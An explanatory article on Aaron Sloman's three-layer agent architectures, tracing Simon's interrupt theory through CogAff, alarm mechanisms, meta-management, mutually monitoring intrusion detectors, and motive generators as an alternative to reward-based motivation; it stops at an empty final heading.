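# Reactive, deliberative and meta-management layers: how layered architectures handle goals

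## What problem were layered control architectures built to solve?

A layered control architecture is a design for an agent, such as an animal, person, robot or program, in which several kinds of mechanism run side by side and share control of what the agent does. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, developed one such design with his students and colleagues, using three kinds of mechanism. Reactive mechanisms respond to conditions as they arise. Deliberative mechanisms construct and compare possible actions before the agent carries any of them out. Meta-management mechanisms monitor the agent's internal processes, especially its deliberation, and redirect them when they go badly. "Architecture" here means the organisation of interacting mechanisms that makes up the agent, rather than any one algorithm or the hardware. Sloman (1996), in *What sort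 of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, compared it to the architecture of a building or a large organisation.

In its simplest sense, purposive control steers a system towards some state and corrects it when it strays. A feedback controller does this by measuring the gap between the present state and a reference state and acting to shrink it. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off accordingly. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) based a general account of purpose on this kind of feedback and became one of the founding texts of cybernetics. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Norbert Wiener's wartime work with Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The predictor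 was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the closing of a gap.

Whether or not a thermostat has a purpose of its own, its abilities are limited. It cannot compare methods it has not tried, so it cannot detect that shutting a window would warm the room with less energy than running the boiler. It also cannot change its aim, and will go on heating a house that has been empty for a month. Because it has only one aim, it never has to resolve a conflict between aims. Installing a separate controller for each aim works well as long as each controller has its own equipment, but conflicts arise when several aims need the same hands or the same thinking time.

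### Several motives and one processor

*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) is the classic statement of this problem. Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first programs that played chess and solved problems, was responding to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser had objected in 1963 that human thinking grows and develops, begins in close association with emotion, and serves many motives at once, and that no existing program did any of this. Simon accepted the description. He left growth for another paper and set out to show that an information-processing theory could account for emotion and multiple motives.

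He began from two assumptions that most such theories shared. The first is that the central nervous system works serially, doing only a few things at a time. Simon put rough numbers on this: in a tenth of a second, its processes affect only about seven "chunks", familiar units such as a digit or a short word. He had behavioural evidence for a narrow span of attention, and he also had an argument from design. Parts that run in parallel and depend closely on one another need something to synchronise them, and the synchroniser will itself work serially. (The argument has little force for parts that hardly interact, a point that matters for the reactive mechanisms in Sloman's scheme.)

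The second assumption is that goals form a hierarchy, so that everything a program does serves the goal at the top. To walk to the 1400 block of a street, a program repeats "walk the length of a block" and "cross an intersection" until it gets there, and each of those breaks down into smaller steps. People do not fit this assumption, because hunger, fear or a sudden movement can interrupt whatever they are doing. They can also have more than one goal at once, as when a speaker wants both to inform an audience and to please it.

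Simon thought that a serial processor could handle more of this than its critics supposed. It first needs a way to stop pursuing a goal, and he listed four conditions for stopping: the goal is achieved, the result is good enough ("satisficing"), the time allowed has run out, or a set of methods has failed. Other goals can then wait in a queue, or take fixed turns if they recur regularly, like the need for sleep. A single goal can also include several conditions at once. Simon's example is a gentleman who satisfies his hunger by dressing for dinner and using a knife and fork to eat cooked roast beef that he obtained legally. Simon saw no reason to call any one of these conditions "the goal".

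A queue, however, works only if the agent's needs together take up a small part of its time and it detects each need early enough to meet it. Hunger, for example, has to start while the animal still has enough reserves to last until it finds food. But threats can appear without warning, and an animal that queues escaping from a predator behind finishing its meal will probably be killed.

Simon therefore added an interrupt system. Some processing must run more or less continuously alongside the main task to notice when something urgent has come up, and it must be able to set the current task aside, temporarily or for good. Interruptions come from events in the environment, bodily needs, and associations in memory, such as a recollection that arouses anxiety. For needs such as hunger and thirst, he described a simple mechanism in which the drive grows with the hours of deprivation and interrupts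 the current activity when it crosses a threshold.

Simon thought much of what people call emotion was this system at work. He argued that emotion usually helps, and that it disrupts behaviour only when a stimulus is so persistent that it keeps interrupting the response it triggered. He also expected practice to reduce the need for interruption. A novice cyclist, for example, keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, but with practice can talk and watch the road at the same time.

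Simon's argument is persuasive within its limits and explains a lot with few mechanisms. He gave less attention to the opposite danger, that an agent might be interrupted so often that it finishes nothing. He offered practice as one remedy and suggested that a strong current drive makes an organism less sensitive to distraction, but he did not describe a mechanism to protect thinking already under way. Much of the later work at Birmingham starts from that gap.

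Sloman (1978) reached the same problem in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* by trying to explain ordinary resourcefulness, such as how people deal with spilt milk, lost keys and illegible handwriting. He concluded that it requires a system able to act on many motives at once. In the middle of one action, the system must be able to notice something it was not looking for, and to interrupt or modify what it is doing. It must also search its skills for one that suits an unforeseen need, and relate the effects of its present action to purposes other than those that prompted it.

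To support the last of these abilities, Sloman proposed an index that links each process under way to the motives behind it. If an agent does something for one purpose and accidentally achieves a second, the index shows which other activities were serving the second purpose. The agent can then stop any that don't also serve another unfulfilled purpose. Sloman also concluded that an agent that must act fast in a complicated world will need many rules of thumb, including rules for choosing among rules. Contrary to much of economics, he held that these rules need not have any overall tendency to maximise "utility".

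Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, extended the argument to emotion. When a motive is fulfilled or violated, in reality or only in imagination, this can disturb processes that other motives have started. They argued that understanding emotions therefore requires understanding motives, which leads to studying the whole architecture of a mind.

Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, listed the main features of the problem, which they credited to Simon and to Sloman's earlier papers. People have several independent motives that do not derive from one top-level goal. They cannot assess and plan for all of these together, and they cannot be in two places at once. Their knowledge is always incomplete. Some events are outside their control and happen too fast for them to think through the consequences. They must sometimes let other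 events interrupt them, but they cannot function if they are interrupted continually.

Each requirement on the list is ordinary, but meeting them all in one agent is hard because thinking takes up the same limited time as everything else the agent does. An agent with ten urgent goals doesn't have time to work out carefully which one most deserves careful thought. Beaudoin and Sloman called this part of the problem "deliberation scheduling", which means deciding in what order to assess goals and plan for them.

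### Requirements first, mechanisms second

Sloman and his colleagues use what they call the design-based approach. They first list what an agent has to be able to do, and in what sort of world, and then ask what mechanisms could meet those requirements. In notes to the online edition of his book, Sloman contrasts this "designer stance" with the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who explained what a thing does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The designer stance involves working out what functions a thing's parts perform, without presuming that the thing is rational, so it can be applied even to a microbe.

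Beaudoin and Sloman illustrated the approach in their 1991 proposal with a nursery of robot babies in the care of an immobile machine, the "nursemaid". The babies can fall into ditches, run out of charge, fall ill and, when crowded together, start hitting one another. The infirmary can reasonably take three at a time. Simple "nanny" robots report problems to the nursemaid and carry out its instructions, but the nursemaid can process only so much information and cannot respond to every report. If it spends its time perfecting a plan for one sick baby, another may fall into a ditch, so its designer has to give it a way to decide which report to think about first.

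If a program of this kind copes with its task, its designer has shown that a certain arrangement of mechanisms is enough for that task, but not that people or animals have the same arrangement. Sloman accepted that a psychologist would want a model to match the organism's internal states, and that such a match may be very hard to detect. He also didn't expect requirements to single out one design. He described a space of possible designs and a space of "niches", or sets of requirements, and thought the relations between the two would mostly be trade-offs. He acknowledged that the implementations lagged far behind the speculation. His three layers are therefore best read as a proposal about which broad kinds of mechanism a human-like agent needs.

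### The three layers in one example

An invented example shows how the layers divide the work. A delivery robot is carrying a parcel down a hospital corridor when a trolley rolls into its path, and it brakes. The trolley stays where it is, so the robot compares the routes on its map and chooses a detour through the next ward. The ward door is locked, so the robot comes back and plans again. Because its map still shows the door as open, the planner produces the same detour. After the fourth round, the robot detects from a record of its own planning that it keeps producing the same plan. It drops the errand and moves on to its next delivery.

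The braking is reactive because a sensor reading triggers it, and the robot does not need to represent what would happen if it carried on. To take the detour, the robot must represent alternative actions, evaluate them and choose among them before performing any, which Sloman says a purely reactive system cannot do. If a plan consists of K choices with N options each, there are about N^K possible plans, so six junctions with four exits each give 4,096 routes. Searching an internal model is quicker and safer than driving every route, which would take days and might damage the robot.

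Meta-management is responsible for dropping the errand. Each round of planning was sensible, given the map, and the agent can detect the fault only by comparing one round with the next. Sloman argued that deliberation can become as rigid as reaction, and that an agent therefore benefits from recording its problems and decisions and judging them against very general objectives, such as not wasting a lot of time on problems that turn out to be insoluble.

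A robot with a simple counter would behave identically in this episode. The rule "give up after four failures" takes one line of code and is close to the discouragement that Simon listed among the ways of ending a goal. But the counter can detect only the fault it was installed to detect, whereas a robot that can examine a record of its own planning might also discover that it plans too slowly, or that one errand keeps spoiling another. Sloman's categories concern mechanisms inside the agent, and a single piece of behaviour often doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

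### From the 1978 book to the CogAff papers

The three layers took about twenty years to reach this form. Sloman's 1978 book describes central administrative processes and a set of monitors rather than three layers. It also describes "retrospective analysis", which reviews beliefs, procedures and plans using past records and looks like an ancestor of meta-management. The paper with Croucher followed in 1981. Sloman's "Motives, mechanisms and emotions" (1987) developed the idea of a motive's insistence, its tendency to capture limited attention. Luc Beaudoin's doctoral thesis at Birmingham, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents*, is from 1994. *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes* (Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright, 1994) summarised the university's Cognition and Affect project, described it as an extension of Simon's ideas, and listed meta-management among its themes.

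Sloman's 1996 talk set out the reactive, deliberative and meta-management subsystems together. The project's name, shortened to CogAff, then became associated with a series of papers from about 2000 to 2005. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), the published version of a 1999 lecture, Sloman combines the three layers with a division into perception, central processing and action to form the grid that is central to the CogAff schema.

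The same vocabulary can describe language-model agents, a newer kind of system in which a language model (a program trained to predict text) chooses the steps of a task and acts through software tools. The software around the model is called its scaffold. It supplies the model's prompts, memory and tools, calls the model repeatedly, and runs checks.

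## What does each layer in the CogAff schema do?

The CogAff schema is a grid of nine boxes for sorting the mechanisms an agent may contain. The columns are perception, central processing and action, and the rows are the reactive, deliberative and meta-management layers. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, called the schema a crude first draft and expected a much richer one to replace it.

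Sloman divides perception and action into layers too, because both work at several levels of abstraction. Detecting a flash takes much less machinery than seeing that a rotten tree is dangerous, and tensing a muscle takes much less than parking a car.

| Layer | Perception | Central processing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-management | Seeing happiness in a face | Detecting that planning has gone round in a circle, and stopping it | Greeting a friend |
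| Deliberative | Seeing danger in a rotten tree | Comparing two routes before setting out | Parking a car |
| Reactive | Detecting a flash | Letting the strongest of several competing impulses win | Contracting a muscle |

Sloman lists these examples of perception and action but doesn't assign each one to a box, and some could go elsewhere. Seeing happiness in a face belongs in the top row because it requires concepts of mental states, which meta-management applies to the agent's own mind. Greeting a friend belongs there too, because it is meant to affect what the friend thinks or feels. Sloman would exclude from the top row a neural network that only labels photographs "happy" or "sad", because its labels aren't connected to any account of what happiness is.

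Any of the boxes may be empty. An insect might have only the bottom row, and a chess program might have a powerful planner with almost no perception or action. If each box is either filled or empty, there are 511 combinations with at least one mechanism, not counting the different ways to connect the parts. Many of these would be useless, such as an agent that can perceive but cannot act. Sloman wanted researchers to work through the possibilities systematically and ask what mental states each design could support. He hoped this would eventually produce something like the periodic table, though far more complex.

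H-CogAff, an instance of the CogAff schema, is Sloman's outline of a human-like architecture. It has mechanisms in all three layers, along with alarm mechanisms and a variable attention filter that protects current thinking from interruption. At the top, it has several high-level styles of control, which Sloman calls "personae". H-CogAff is a sketch of a specification, and a programmer would have to settle many details before running it. The architecture also develops over time. A newborn's lacks many of an adult's abilities, and Sloman thinks the upper layers take years to develop, so he objects to researchers defining an architecture as something fixed.

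### Layers that run at the same time

The rows of the grid run concurrently. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) rejected the view that they are stages, with information entering at the bottom, rising to the top and coming back down as action. People's senses and muscles stay connected to the world while they are awake, even when they are thinking, so a human-like agent needs many processes that run at the same time, at different speeds, and affect one another. An arrow in a diagram of H-CogAff therefore shows information or control passing between two parts that both keep running, not one step ending and another beginning as in a flow chart.

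Early AI researchers had little chance to build such systems. If a computer needs twenty minutes to find the rim of a teacup in an image, as in Sloman's illustration, a robot can't watch the cup while reaching for it. Concurrent layers can share a single processor if it switches rapidly among their processes and memory preserves the state of each one. Some kinds of continuous control may need special hardware, though.

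Layers that run at the same time can also conflict. The hospital robot's planner may have just chosen the corridor as the best route when the reactive layer brakes for a trolley. The reactive layer brakes without input from the planner, which may keep working on the route while the robot is stopped.

### What reactive mechanisms can do

In the simplest reactive mechanisms, information lasts only as long as its cause, so the robot's sensor reading represents the trolley only while the trolley is there. Goals are also implicit. The robot doesn't need to represent the aim of avoiding collisions, because that aim consists entirely in how the sensor drives the brake. Sloman contrasts this with systems that keep explicit, lasting records of their goals, which can later interact with other information.

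A reactive mechanism needs a suitable response for each kind of situation before the situation arises. Evolution, training or a designer has to supply it. Reactive systems are fast, and a well-prepared one can match much of the outward behaviour of a system that plans, but they need storage for special cases. Suppose a hospital has 50 rooms and a robot stores a route from each room to every other, making 2,450 routes. If ten doors may each be open or locked, there are 1,024 arrangements of the doors, and a complete table would need about 2.5 million entries. A clever designer could compress the table, since many entries would be duplicates, but a planner could use one map and a search method instead.

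Behaviour may not reveal the mechanism behind it, as with the hospital robot's counter. In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) compared an animal that escapes through a genetically determined reaction with one that understands what a threat implies and decides to leave. He argued that, in principle, infinitely many architectures, including a tangled one with no layers, could produce any given lifetime of behaviour.

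Sloman partly addressed the problem of inferring an architecture from behaviour by adding other constraints. Evolution must have been able to produce the proposed architecture, brains must be able to run it within their limits of time, memory and energy, and it must account for a wide range of human abilities. These constraints rule out an enormous lookup table as a theory of the human mind, but they don't establish that the mind has three layers, since a different division might satisfy them equally well. The problem is easier with an artificial agent because its designers can inspect the mechanism directly.

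### Choosing between options and planning ahead

Researchers use the word "deliberative" in different ways. Some apply it to any component that evaluates two possible actions and selects one, but a fairly simple neural network can do that. In a "winner-takes-all" network, units that stand for different actions suppress one another until only the most active is left. If an animal is thirsty and a predator appears, the unit for fleeing may suppress the unit for drinking. The network selects an action without representing what would happen if the animal fled or drank.

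Sloman calls such a mechanism "proto-deliberative" and counts it as reactive. He uses "deliberation" to mean considering, evaluating and selecting among alternative multi-step actions, using a formalism with compositional semantics, in which the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. "Move the chair to the shelf, then climb on it" and "climb on the chair, then move it to the shelf" contain the same two actions, but only the first is a sensible way to reach a book. A planner that can combine actions like this can also construct plans that are new to both it and its designer.

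Many intermediate designs exist, and Sloman did not claim that this was the one correct boundary. He wanted researchers to agree on their terms so that they would stop misunderstanding one another. The distinction still matters for goals. A winner-takes-all network can select which of two drives controls the body now, but an agent has to look several steps ahead to find out that satisfying one drive first would make the other easier to satisfy.

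Unlike a simple choice, planning of this kind requires a workspace, a temporary memory in which the agent can build a plan, keep it while building another, and compare the two. It also requires knowledge in a reusable form. A reactive mechanism might contain a ready-made link between seeing a chair and sitting down, but a planner needs the more general fact that chairs support weight, so that it can also use the chair to reach a shelf or hold a heavy box.

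The deliberative layer must also be able to represent a situation without treating it as real. When the robot considers a route through the next ward, it represents itself at the far end of that ward. If the robot stored this in its ordinary record of its position, it might start unloading the parcel in the wrong place. One solution Sloman describes is to hold such information in an "encapsulated" mode that blocks its normal uses. The same facility would let an agent think about the past, consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, or follow a story. Logicians have tried to solve related problems by adding operators to their notation, whereas Sloman's proposal changes the architecture and can leave the notation as it is.

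Deliberation takes time, and only a relatively small number of large-brained species have the resource-intensive biological machinery for structured thinking of this kind. It also inherits every error in the agent's model of the world, which is how the robot with the outdated map ended up at the locked door. It can be worth evolving or building where situations vary too much for ready-made responses, or where trying things out for real is dangerous.

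Explicit, lasting records of goals also allow a goal to survive long periods in which nothing activates it. Sloman's example is a wish for revenge against one individual for one particular act. The wish may be dormant most of the time, and many species lack the machinery to have it at all. A drive that consists only of a current level of activation cannot specify who did what to whom.

### Alarm mechanisms and their errors

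An agent is vulnerable while it is planning, and an alarm mechanism gives it some protection. An alarm, in Sloman's sense, runs all the time and normally only monitors other processes, both in the outside world and within the agent. When it detects the pattern of an emergency, it can redirect a large part of the system at once. The alarm is a reactive mechanism in the central column of the grid, connected to many other components, rather than a fourth layer.

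An alarm can have drastic effects. Sloman's examples in animals are freezing, fleeing, feeding, fighting and mating. The effects can also be milder, such as slowing the agent down or prompting a more thorough analysis of its options.

An alarm has to act before careful reasoning could finish, so it relies on rough pattern recognition. Someone who jumps back from a garden hose has reacted to a long, curved shape on the ground without waiting to find out whether it was a snake. Because the recognition is rough, the alarm may go off when there is no danger (a false positive) or miss a real danger that doesn't fit the pattern (a false negative). Making the alarm more sensitive reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

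A well-designed alarm mechanism can have a high rate of false alarms. Suppose that failing to flee from a predator harms an animal 99 times as much as fleeing from nothing. If p is the probability that a predator is there, fleeing is worthwhile when 99p is greater than 1 − p, or whenever p is above 0.01. An animal that fled every time the probability was just above that level would flee needlessly about 99 times in 100, but would still do better than one that waited for proof. The threshold would be higher if each false alarm also ruined an hour of difficult planning.

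Training can reduce both kinds of error, and Sloman thinks alarms need to be trainable because neither evolution nor a designer can foresee every change in the environment. Emotional learning can mean no longer reacting to things that used to cause fright, or limiting the harm the reaction does, as someone in charge of a dangerous machine must learn to do. Meta-management can help by controlling when an alarm may interrupt other processes, for example by adjusting the attention filter.

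Sloman explains several emotional states as patterns of this kind of interruption and redirection. Being startled needs only old reactive machinery, whereas apprehension about a risky plan also requires the ability to represent the plan and what might go wrong with it. In their 1981 paper, Sloman and Croucher argued that mechanisms an intelligent agent needs in a fast-changing world also make emotional states possible. Many readers took this to mean that an intelligent agent must have emotions, which Sloman considers a misreading. The 1981 argument does not imply that the states themselves are useful, and some of them get in the way of sensible decisions.

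Sloman made a similar complaint about the neurologist Antonio Damasio's well-known argument from the effects of frontal lobe damage. Such damage impairs both intelligence and emotion, but this could happen because the two depend on a common mechanism, without either depending on the other. Sloman's objection is logically sound, but it leaves open whether the two are in fact independent, which a thought experiment about architectures cannot settle.

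### Monitoring, evaluation and control

Sloman took the label "meta-management" from Beaudoin's thesis because it suggests control as well as observation. The layer gathers information about the agent's internal processes (monitoring), compares that information with some standard (evaluation) and changes the processes (control). The hospital robot did all three when it recorded its plans, classed the repetition as wasted effort and dropped the errand.

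A system can have some of these without the others. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software tracing tools, which record chains of events inside a program so that developers can analyse them later. The program is observed, but it generally doesn't use the record to regulate itself. Conversely, a timer that stops every planning process after two seconds controls the planning without evaluating how it is going.

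Monitoring ranges from trivial to elaborate. A program that checks one of its registers (small stores inside a processor) has examined its own state, but Sloman regards this as trivial introspection. For non-trivial introspection, he requires a self-observation subsystem that runs at the same time as the processes it observes, describes them in general terms such as plans, beliefs or decisions, and keeps the descriptions in a lasting form that can serve many purposes. The hospital robot's counter is near the trivial end of the range, while a record of which goal each plan served and why it failed would be much closer to the elaborate end.

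To use such a record, the agent needs what Sloman calls "meta-semantic competence", the ability to represent things that themselves represent something. His example is a man who believes there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy. To understand him, someone else must represent both the belief and the goal without sharing either. The same ability is useful for reviewing one's own past thinking. An agent that asks whether yesterday's goal was a mistake must be able to represent that goal without automatically pursuing it again.

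Control may affect only the present case, as when the agent changes a parameter or switches methods. It may also alter a module so that the agent behaves differently in future. Sloman cites HACKER, Gerald Sussman's 1975 program, as an early self-debugging system. If no existing module suits a task, a meta-level mechanism might copy and edit an old one or build a new one.

He argues for adding such a mechanism largely on engineering grounds. A single controller that has to handle every situation becomes very complex. It is often simpler to build several modules for different situations and add another mechanism that decides when to switch between them. Without that mechanism, each module has to keep testing whether it should continue and, if not, which module should take over. With ten modules there are 90 possible handovers, and adding an eleventh could mean revising all the others. If one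 mechanism does the switching, the designer can add the new module together with a description of when it applies.

The supervisor takes up time and memory, and it may abandon a train of thought that was about to succeed. It can also be wrong about what is happening inside the agent. Sloman treats introspection as a kind of perception, and any kind of perception can go wrong. He calls it a tautology to say that nobody can be mistaken about how things seem to them, like saying that a voltmeter can't be wrong about the voltage it reports. The actual voltage in the circuit may still differ from the reading.

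Such mistakes could have serious effects. Sloman suggests that if a system misclassifies its own thoughts as externally caused, the result may resemble what happens in schizophrenia. He offers this as a direction for research and gives no experimental evidence for the mechanism. When controlling its goals, an agent with a faulty picture of its own thinking may correct the wrong process.

### Does every monitor need another monitor?

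One objection to an architecture with only three layers is that it appears to stop at an arbitrary point. If deliberation needs a monitor because it can go wrong, meta-management can also go wrong and seems to need a monitor of its own, and so on without end.

Sloman accepts that higher-level controllers may monitor lower ones, and that the number of levels is unlimited in principle but limited in practice. This is reasonable for a designer, who can stop adding monitors when the next one would not prevent enough errors to be worth including. The series would be infinite only if the designer required a guarantee against all error, which no physical agent can provide. Stopping still leaves the top monitor unchecked, and an attacker or a fault may strike there.

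Catriona Kennedy's doctoral work at Birmingham, which she and Sloman developed under the name "distributed reflection", has no top-level monitor overseeing the others. In the arrangement Sloman describes, several monitors watch the same computer system for signs of intrusion. After training, each monitor can detect anomalies in the main system, in the other monitors and in its own behaviour, and it repairs a defective module by restoring the original code. To escape detection, an intruder therefore has to disable all the monitors simultaneously. Animal immune systems partly inspired the idea, but Sloman doesn't claim that any natural mind works this way.

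The design shows that every component in a finite set can be monitored without an endless hierarchy of monitors. The protection depends on whether the monitors fail independently. If three monitors each have a one-in-ten chance of missing an attack and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If they learned from the same misleading examples and miss the same attacks, the second and third may add almost no protection. A corrupted monitor might also "repair" a healthy one. If two monitors each report the other as faulty, there is no obvious way to resolve the disagreement, but three could use a majority vote.

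A harder form of the objection is that the monitors may apply poor criteria. Kennedy's monitors detect departures from behaviour they have learned to treat as normal, and they repair a fault by restoring the original code. This works well when the original code was sound. If it was poor, or if the agent has always wasted its time in the same way, there may be no anomaly to detect. Mutual monitoring can ensure that the monitors are themselves checked, but not that their criteria are good. Good criteria have to come from the designer, from evolution, or from what the agent learns about the results of its decisions.

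### What existing architectures record about themselves

Nolte and colleagues reviewed how researchers have built this kind of self-monitoring into "computational metacognitive architectures", programs that model human cognition and include some cognition about their own cognition. They cite an earlier survey that found metacognition in only about a third of cognitive architectures. They searched 16 databases, screened the 5,689 records down to 101 relevant reports, and identified 36 architectures.

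The review counts a cognitive system as metacognitive if it uses models of itself when interacting with itself. To be included, a system also had to record its internal processes as episodes located in time and use those records to improve its performance. The total of 36 therefore excludes systems that monitor their present state and then discard the information, although these also have a form of meta-management.

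Some of these architectures keep symbolic traces, which are sequences of identifiable events such as reasoning steps, while others keep numerical measures such as arousal levels. PRODIGY, a system from the early 1990s, can store a solution along with the process that led to it, and use both on new problems. Meta-AQUA keeps traces of its reasoning and, after a failure, uses them to identify which part of its reasoning caused the failure and what it should learn. Other systems use their records to escape repetitive cycles, reduce computation on familiar problems, or set new learning goals.

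In an example from the review, a household robot plans to wash the laundry and hang it out to dry because the forecast is for sunshine, but then the forecast changes to rain. If the robot has kept a trace, or record, of its planning, it can find and revise the decisions that depended on the forecast and leave the rest of its schedule alone. Without the trace, it may have to plan everything again or risk missing a decision that no longer makes sense.

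Nolte and colleagues conclude that such records show promise for adaptability, explanation and overall performance. They also found that many developers drew directly on human psychology rather than earlier architectures, and so kept reinventing similar techniques under different names. The field has no shared standards or benchmarks for comparing the results. A designer can therefore find many examples of what an agent might record about its own thinking, but little evidence about which records are worth keeping.

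## Where do motives come from in these designs?

A planner can find a route to the next ward only after something has made that ward its destination. In many AI programs, a person sets the top-level goal. The Cogsweb Project's *'Noncognitive' States and Processes*, a short piece on objections to AI, raises the question of what sorts of process could produce new motives. Sloman's answer was to give the agent separate mechanisms for producing motives and for working out how to satisfy them.

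### Motives, generators and comparators

A motive specifies something to achieve, prevent or maintain, and it tends to influence what the agent does. It can have the same content as a belief and still play a different role. If the robot finds that the parcel isn't on the ward, it should change any belief that the parcel is there, but if it has the motive that the parcel be there, it should move the parcel.

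Many motives never lead to action. In his 1978 book, Sloman gave several ordinary reasons for this: the motive may be too new or have too low a priority, there may have been no opportunity to act on it, it may depend on a condition that does not yet hold ("do X if Y occurs"), or a moral principle may override it. He proposed a "motivational store" to hold such motives, along with preferences, ideals, plans and descriptions of situations to avoid. The agent can reach anything in the store at any time, whereas a program with a simple stack of goals can reach only the one it added last. Sloman recognised that a designer could leave some motives implicit in the agent's decision procedures, but the agent would then find it much harder to discover why it acts as it does, or to revise how it decides.

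Sloman's 1987 paper on motives and emotions used the term "motivator", which is broader than "motive". According to Beaudoin and Sloman, it covers both representations and mechanisms that tend to produce, modify or select actions in light of the agent's beliefs. Motivators therefore include both motives and the mechanisms that create and compare them.

A motive generator produces a motive when certain conditions hold. In the hospital robot, a low battery reading might trigger a generator that puts "recharge" into the motivational store. This resembles a reflex, except that it produces a goal rather than a movement. Beaudoin's thesis calls the mechanism a "generactivator" because it may also reactivate a motive the agent already has. A second low reading should revive the existing goal of recharging rather than add a duplicate.

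A motive comparator ranks motives or chooses between them. The robot nursemaid in Beaudoin and Sloman's proposal prefers, other things being equal, to look after older, faster and healthier babies. This preference can determine which of two babies in trouble she helps first, but it has no effect when only one is in trouble.

Generators can be products of other mechanisms. For example, someone who has been bitten by a dog may afterwards want to get away whenever a dog approaches, because the bite has left a new tendency to form that wish. A mechanism that creates such tendencies is a generator of generators. An agent could have similar mechanisms for acquiring new comparators.

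Sloman had already described this kind of self-modification in 1978. He thought a robot might change its goals, its rules for producing and comparing goals, and even its mechanisms for making such changes, until its designers could no longer recognise it. It would still need some initial desires and strategies, because without them it would have no basis for deliberating. He concluded that such a robot would act on its own motives, not its designers'. That conclusion needs more support than he gave it. A long history of change can make a robot's motives hard to predict, but so can a damaged memory chip, and nobody would say the damage made them more its own.

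### Top-level motives and derived goals

An agent adopts a derived goal as a means to another goal. For example, a hospital robot that has the goal of delivering a parcel adopts the goal of reaching the ward, and then the goal of getting through the ward door. A top-level motive is one that the agent did not derive from another motive.

A motive's importance does not depend on whether it is top-level or derived. The wish to scratch an itch is top-level but trivial. Finding a telephone to call an ambulance is a derived goal, yet it may matter more than anything else the agent does that day. The same activity can also serve two motives. Someone may swim partly for pleasure and partly because a doctor recommended it, and may well carry on if the medical reason disappears.

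Sloman's 1978 book describes an index that links an agent's activities to the motives behind them, which would let the agent keep track of these links. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that a means to a very important end may matter little if other means are available. For example, if a ward has two doors, the robot has little reason to wait for someone to unlock the first.

Top-level motives still have causes. A low battery causes the robot to want to recharge, and a designer installed the motive generator so that the robot would last through its shift. If the robot itself has no goal of lasting through its shift, recharging is a top-level motive for the robot even though it was a means to an end for the designer. Much of the dispute about reward concerns this difference between an agent's reasons and the reasons for building it that way.

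### Why a planner cannot supply them all

Planners produce many derived goals. In an example from Sloman's 1978 book, an agent wants to go to Liverpool but has no procedure for doing so. It then adopts a new goal, to make a plan for getting there, for which it may already have a procedure, such as finding an atlas that shows both Liverpool and its starting point. But each goal a planner derives this way depends on an earlier one.

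A designer could also have the planner look for worthwhile top-level motives. The planner would then need a standard of what is worthwhile, and "find goals that meet this standard" would already be a top-level goal that the planner had not produced, so at least one motive has to come from outside the planner. This does not show that an agent needs many motive generators, since one very general goal could be enough in principle, and the case for having many depends on timing.

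An agent that checks for new needs only between plans may notice an emergency too late, like the animal in Simon's argument that finishes its meal before it flees. Motive generators avoid this delay by running asynchronously. Each responds to its own conditions without waiting for the planner to finish or ask for a goal. In the nursery, the nannies' reports reach the nursemaid as "motive signals" while she is busy with something else. Beaudoin and Sloman treat the nannies as part of her perceptual and motor systems, although they are separate robots.

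The disadvantage is that new motives may arrive at the worst time for the agent to think about them, so these designs also need an attention filter.

### Sloman's design for motivation without reward

In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, Sloman (2009) argued that motivation can be "architecture-based", meaning that an agent forms a motive because it has a mechanism that produces that kind of motive in those conditions. The mechanism need not calculate any benefit to the agent. Sloman did not deny that agents acquire some goals because they expect a reward from achieving them, but he rejected the common assumption that they acquire all goals this way.

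He supported this with a minimal design. One mechanism perceives processes in the agent's surroundings and stores descriptions of them as beliefs. A second copies one of these descriptions into a store of desires. A third selects a desire, and a planner looks for actions that would bring about what the desire describes.

A hypothetical robot watches a child play and stores three beliefs: a spoon fell into a tin, a door swung shut, and a cat walked under a table. Its motive generator picks beliefs at random to copy, and it copies the first two. The robot now wants a spoon to fall into the tin and the door to swing shut. It can pursue only one of these at a time, and its rule is to choose the most recent, which is the spoon.

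By now the tin is upside down and the spoon is under a cushion. The planner therefore produces a four-step plan: turn the tin over, move the cushion, pick up the spoon, and drop it into the tin. The robot carries out the plan, perceives that the spoon has fallen into the tin, and removes the desire from the store.

A reward-based robot would have made its choice differently. It might have estimated a 60% chance of getting the spoon into the tin, with a reward of 5 for success, and a 90% chance of shutting the door, with a reward of 2. It would then have chosen the spoon because 0.6 × 5 = 3 is greater than 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Sloman's design uses no such numbers in the lot or in the selection rule, which depends only on the order in which the desires arrived. The planner may well prefer a plan with four steps to one with nine, but this comparison is between ways of reaching a goal the robot already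 has and does not explain why it has that goal.

Sloman put a goal between the trigger and the behaviour because no fixed movement fits every arrangement of a room. Evolution or a designer could have connected the sight of a falling spoon directly to an arm movement, but that movement would work only if the spoon and the tin were in the right places. If the trigger produces a goal instead, the agent can work out an action that suits its situation, even if neither evolution nor the designer foresaw that situation.

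A mechanism that creates apparently pointless goals could still be useful. A young animal that tries to reproduce what it has seen will learn about containers, lids and falling objects, and may need that knowledge later. It doesn't have to expect the benefit, or be capable of understanding it. Similarly, most animals mate without knowing that it leads to offspring.

Copying events at random would work poorly for a real animal. The robot might copy the cat's walk, which it cannot bring about, or a child's fall down the stairs, which it should prevent. A practical version would need biases towards some kinds of event and comparators to reject dangerous goals. The minimal design therefore shows only that motives can arise without expected reward. It does not model any particular infant or provide evidence about how common such motives are in nature.

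### Did reward build the generator?

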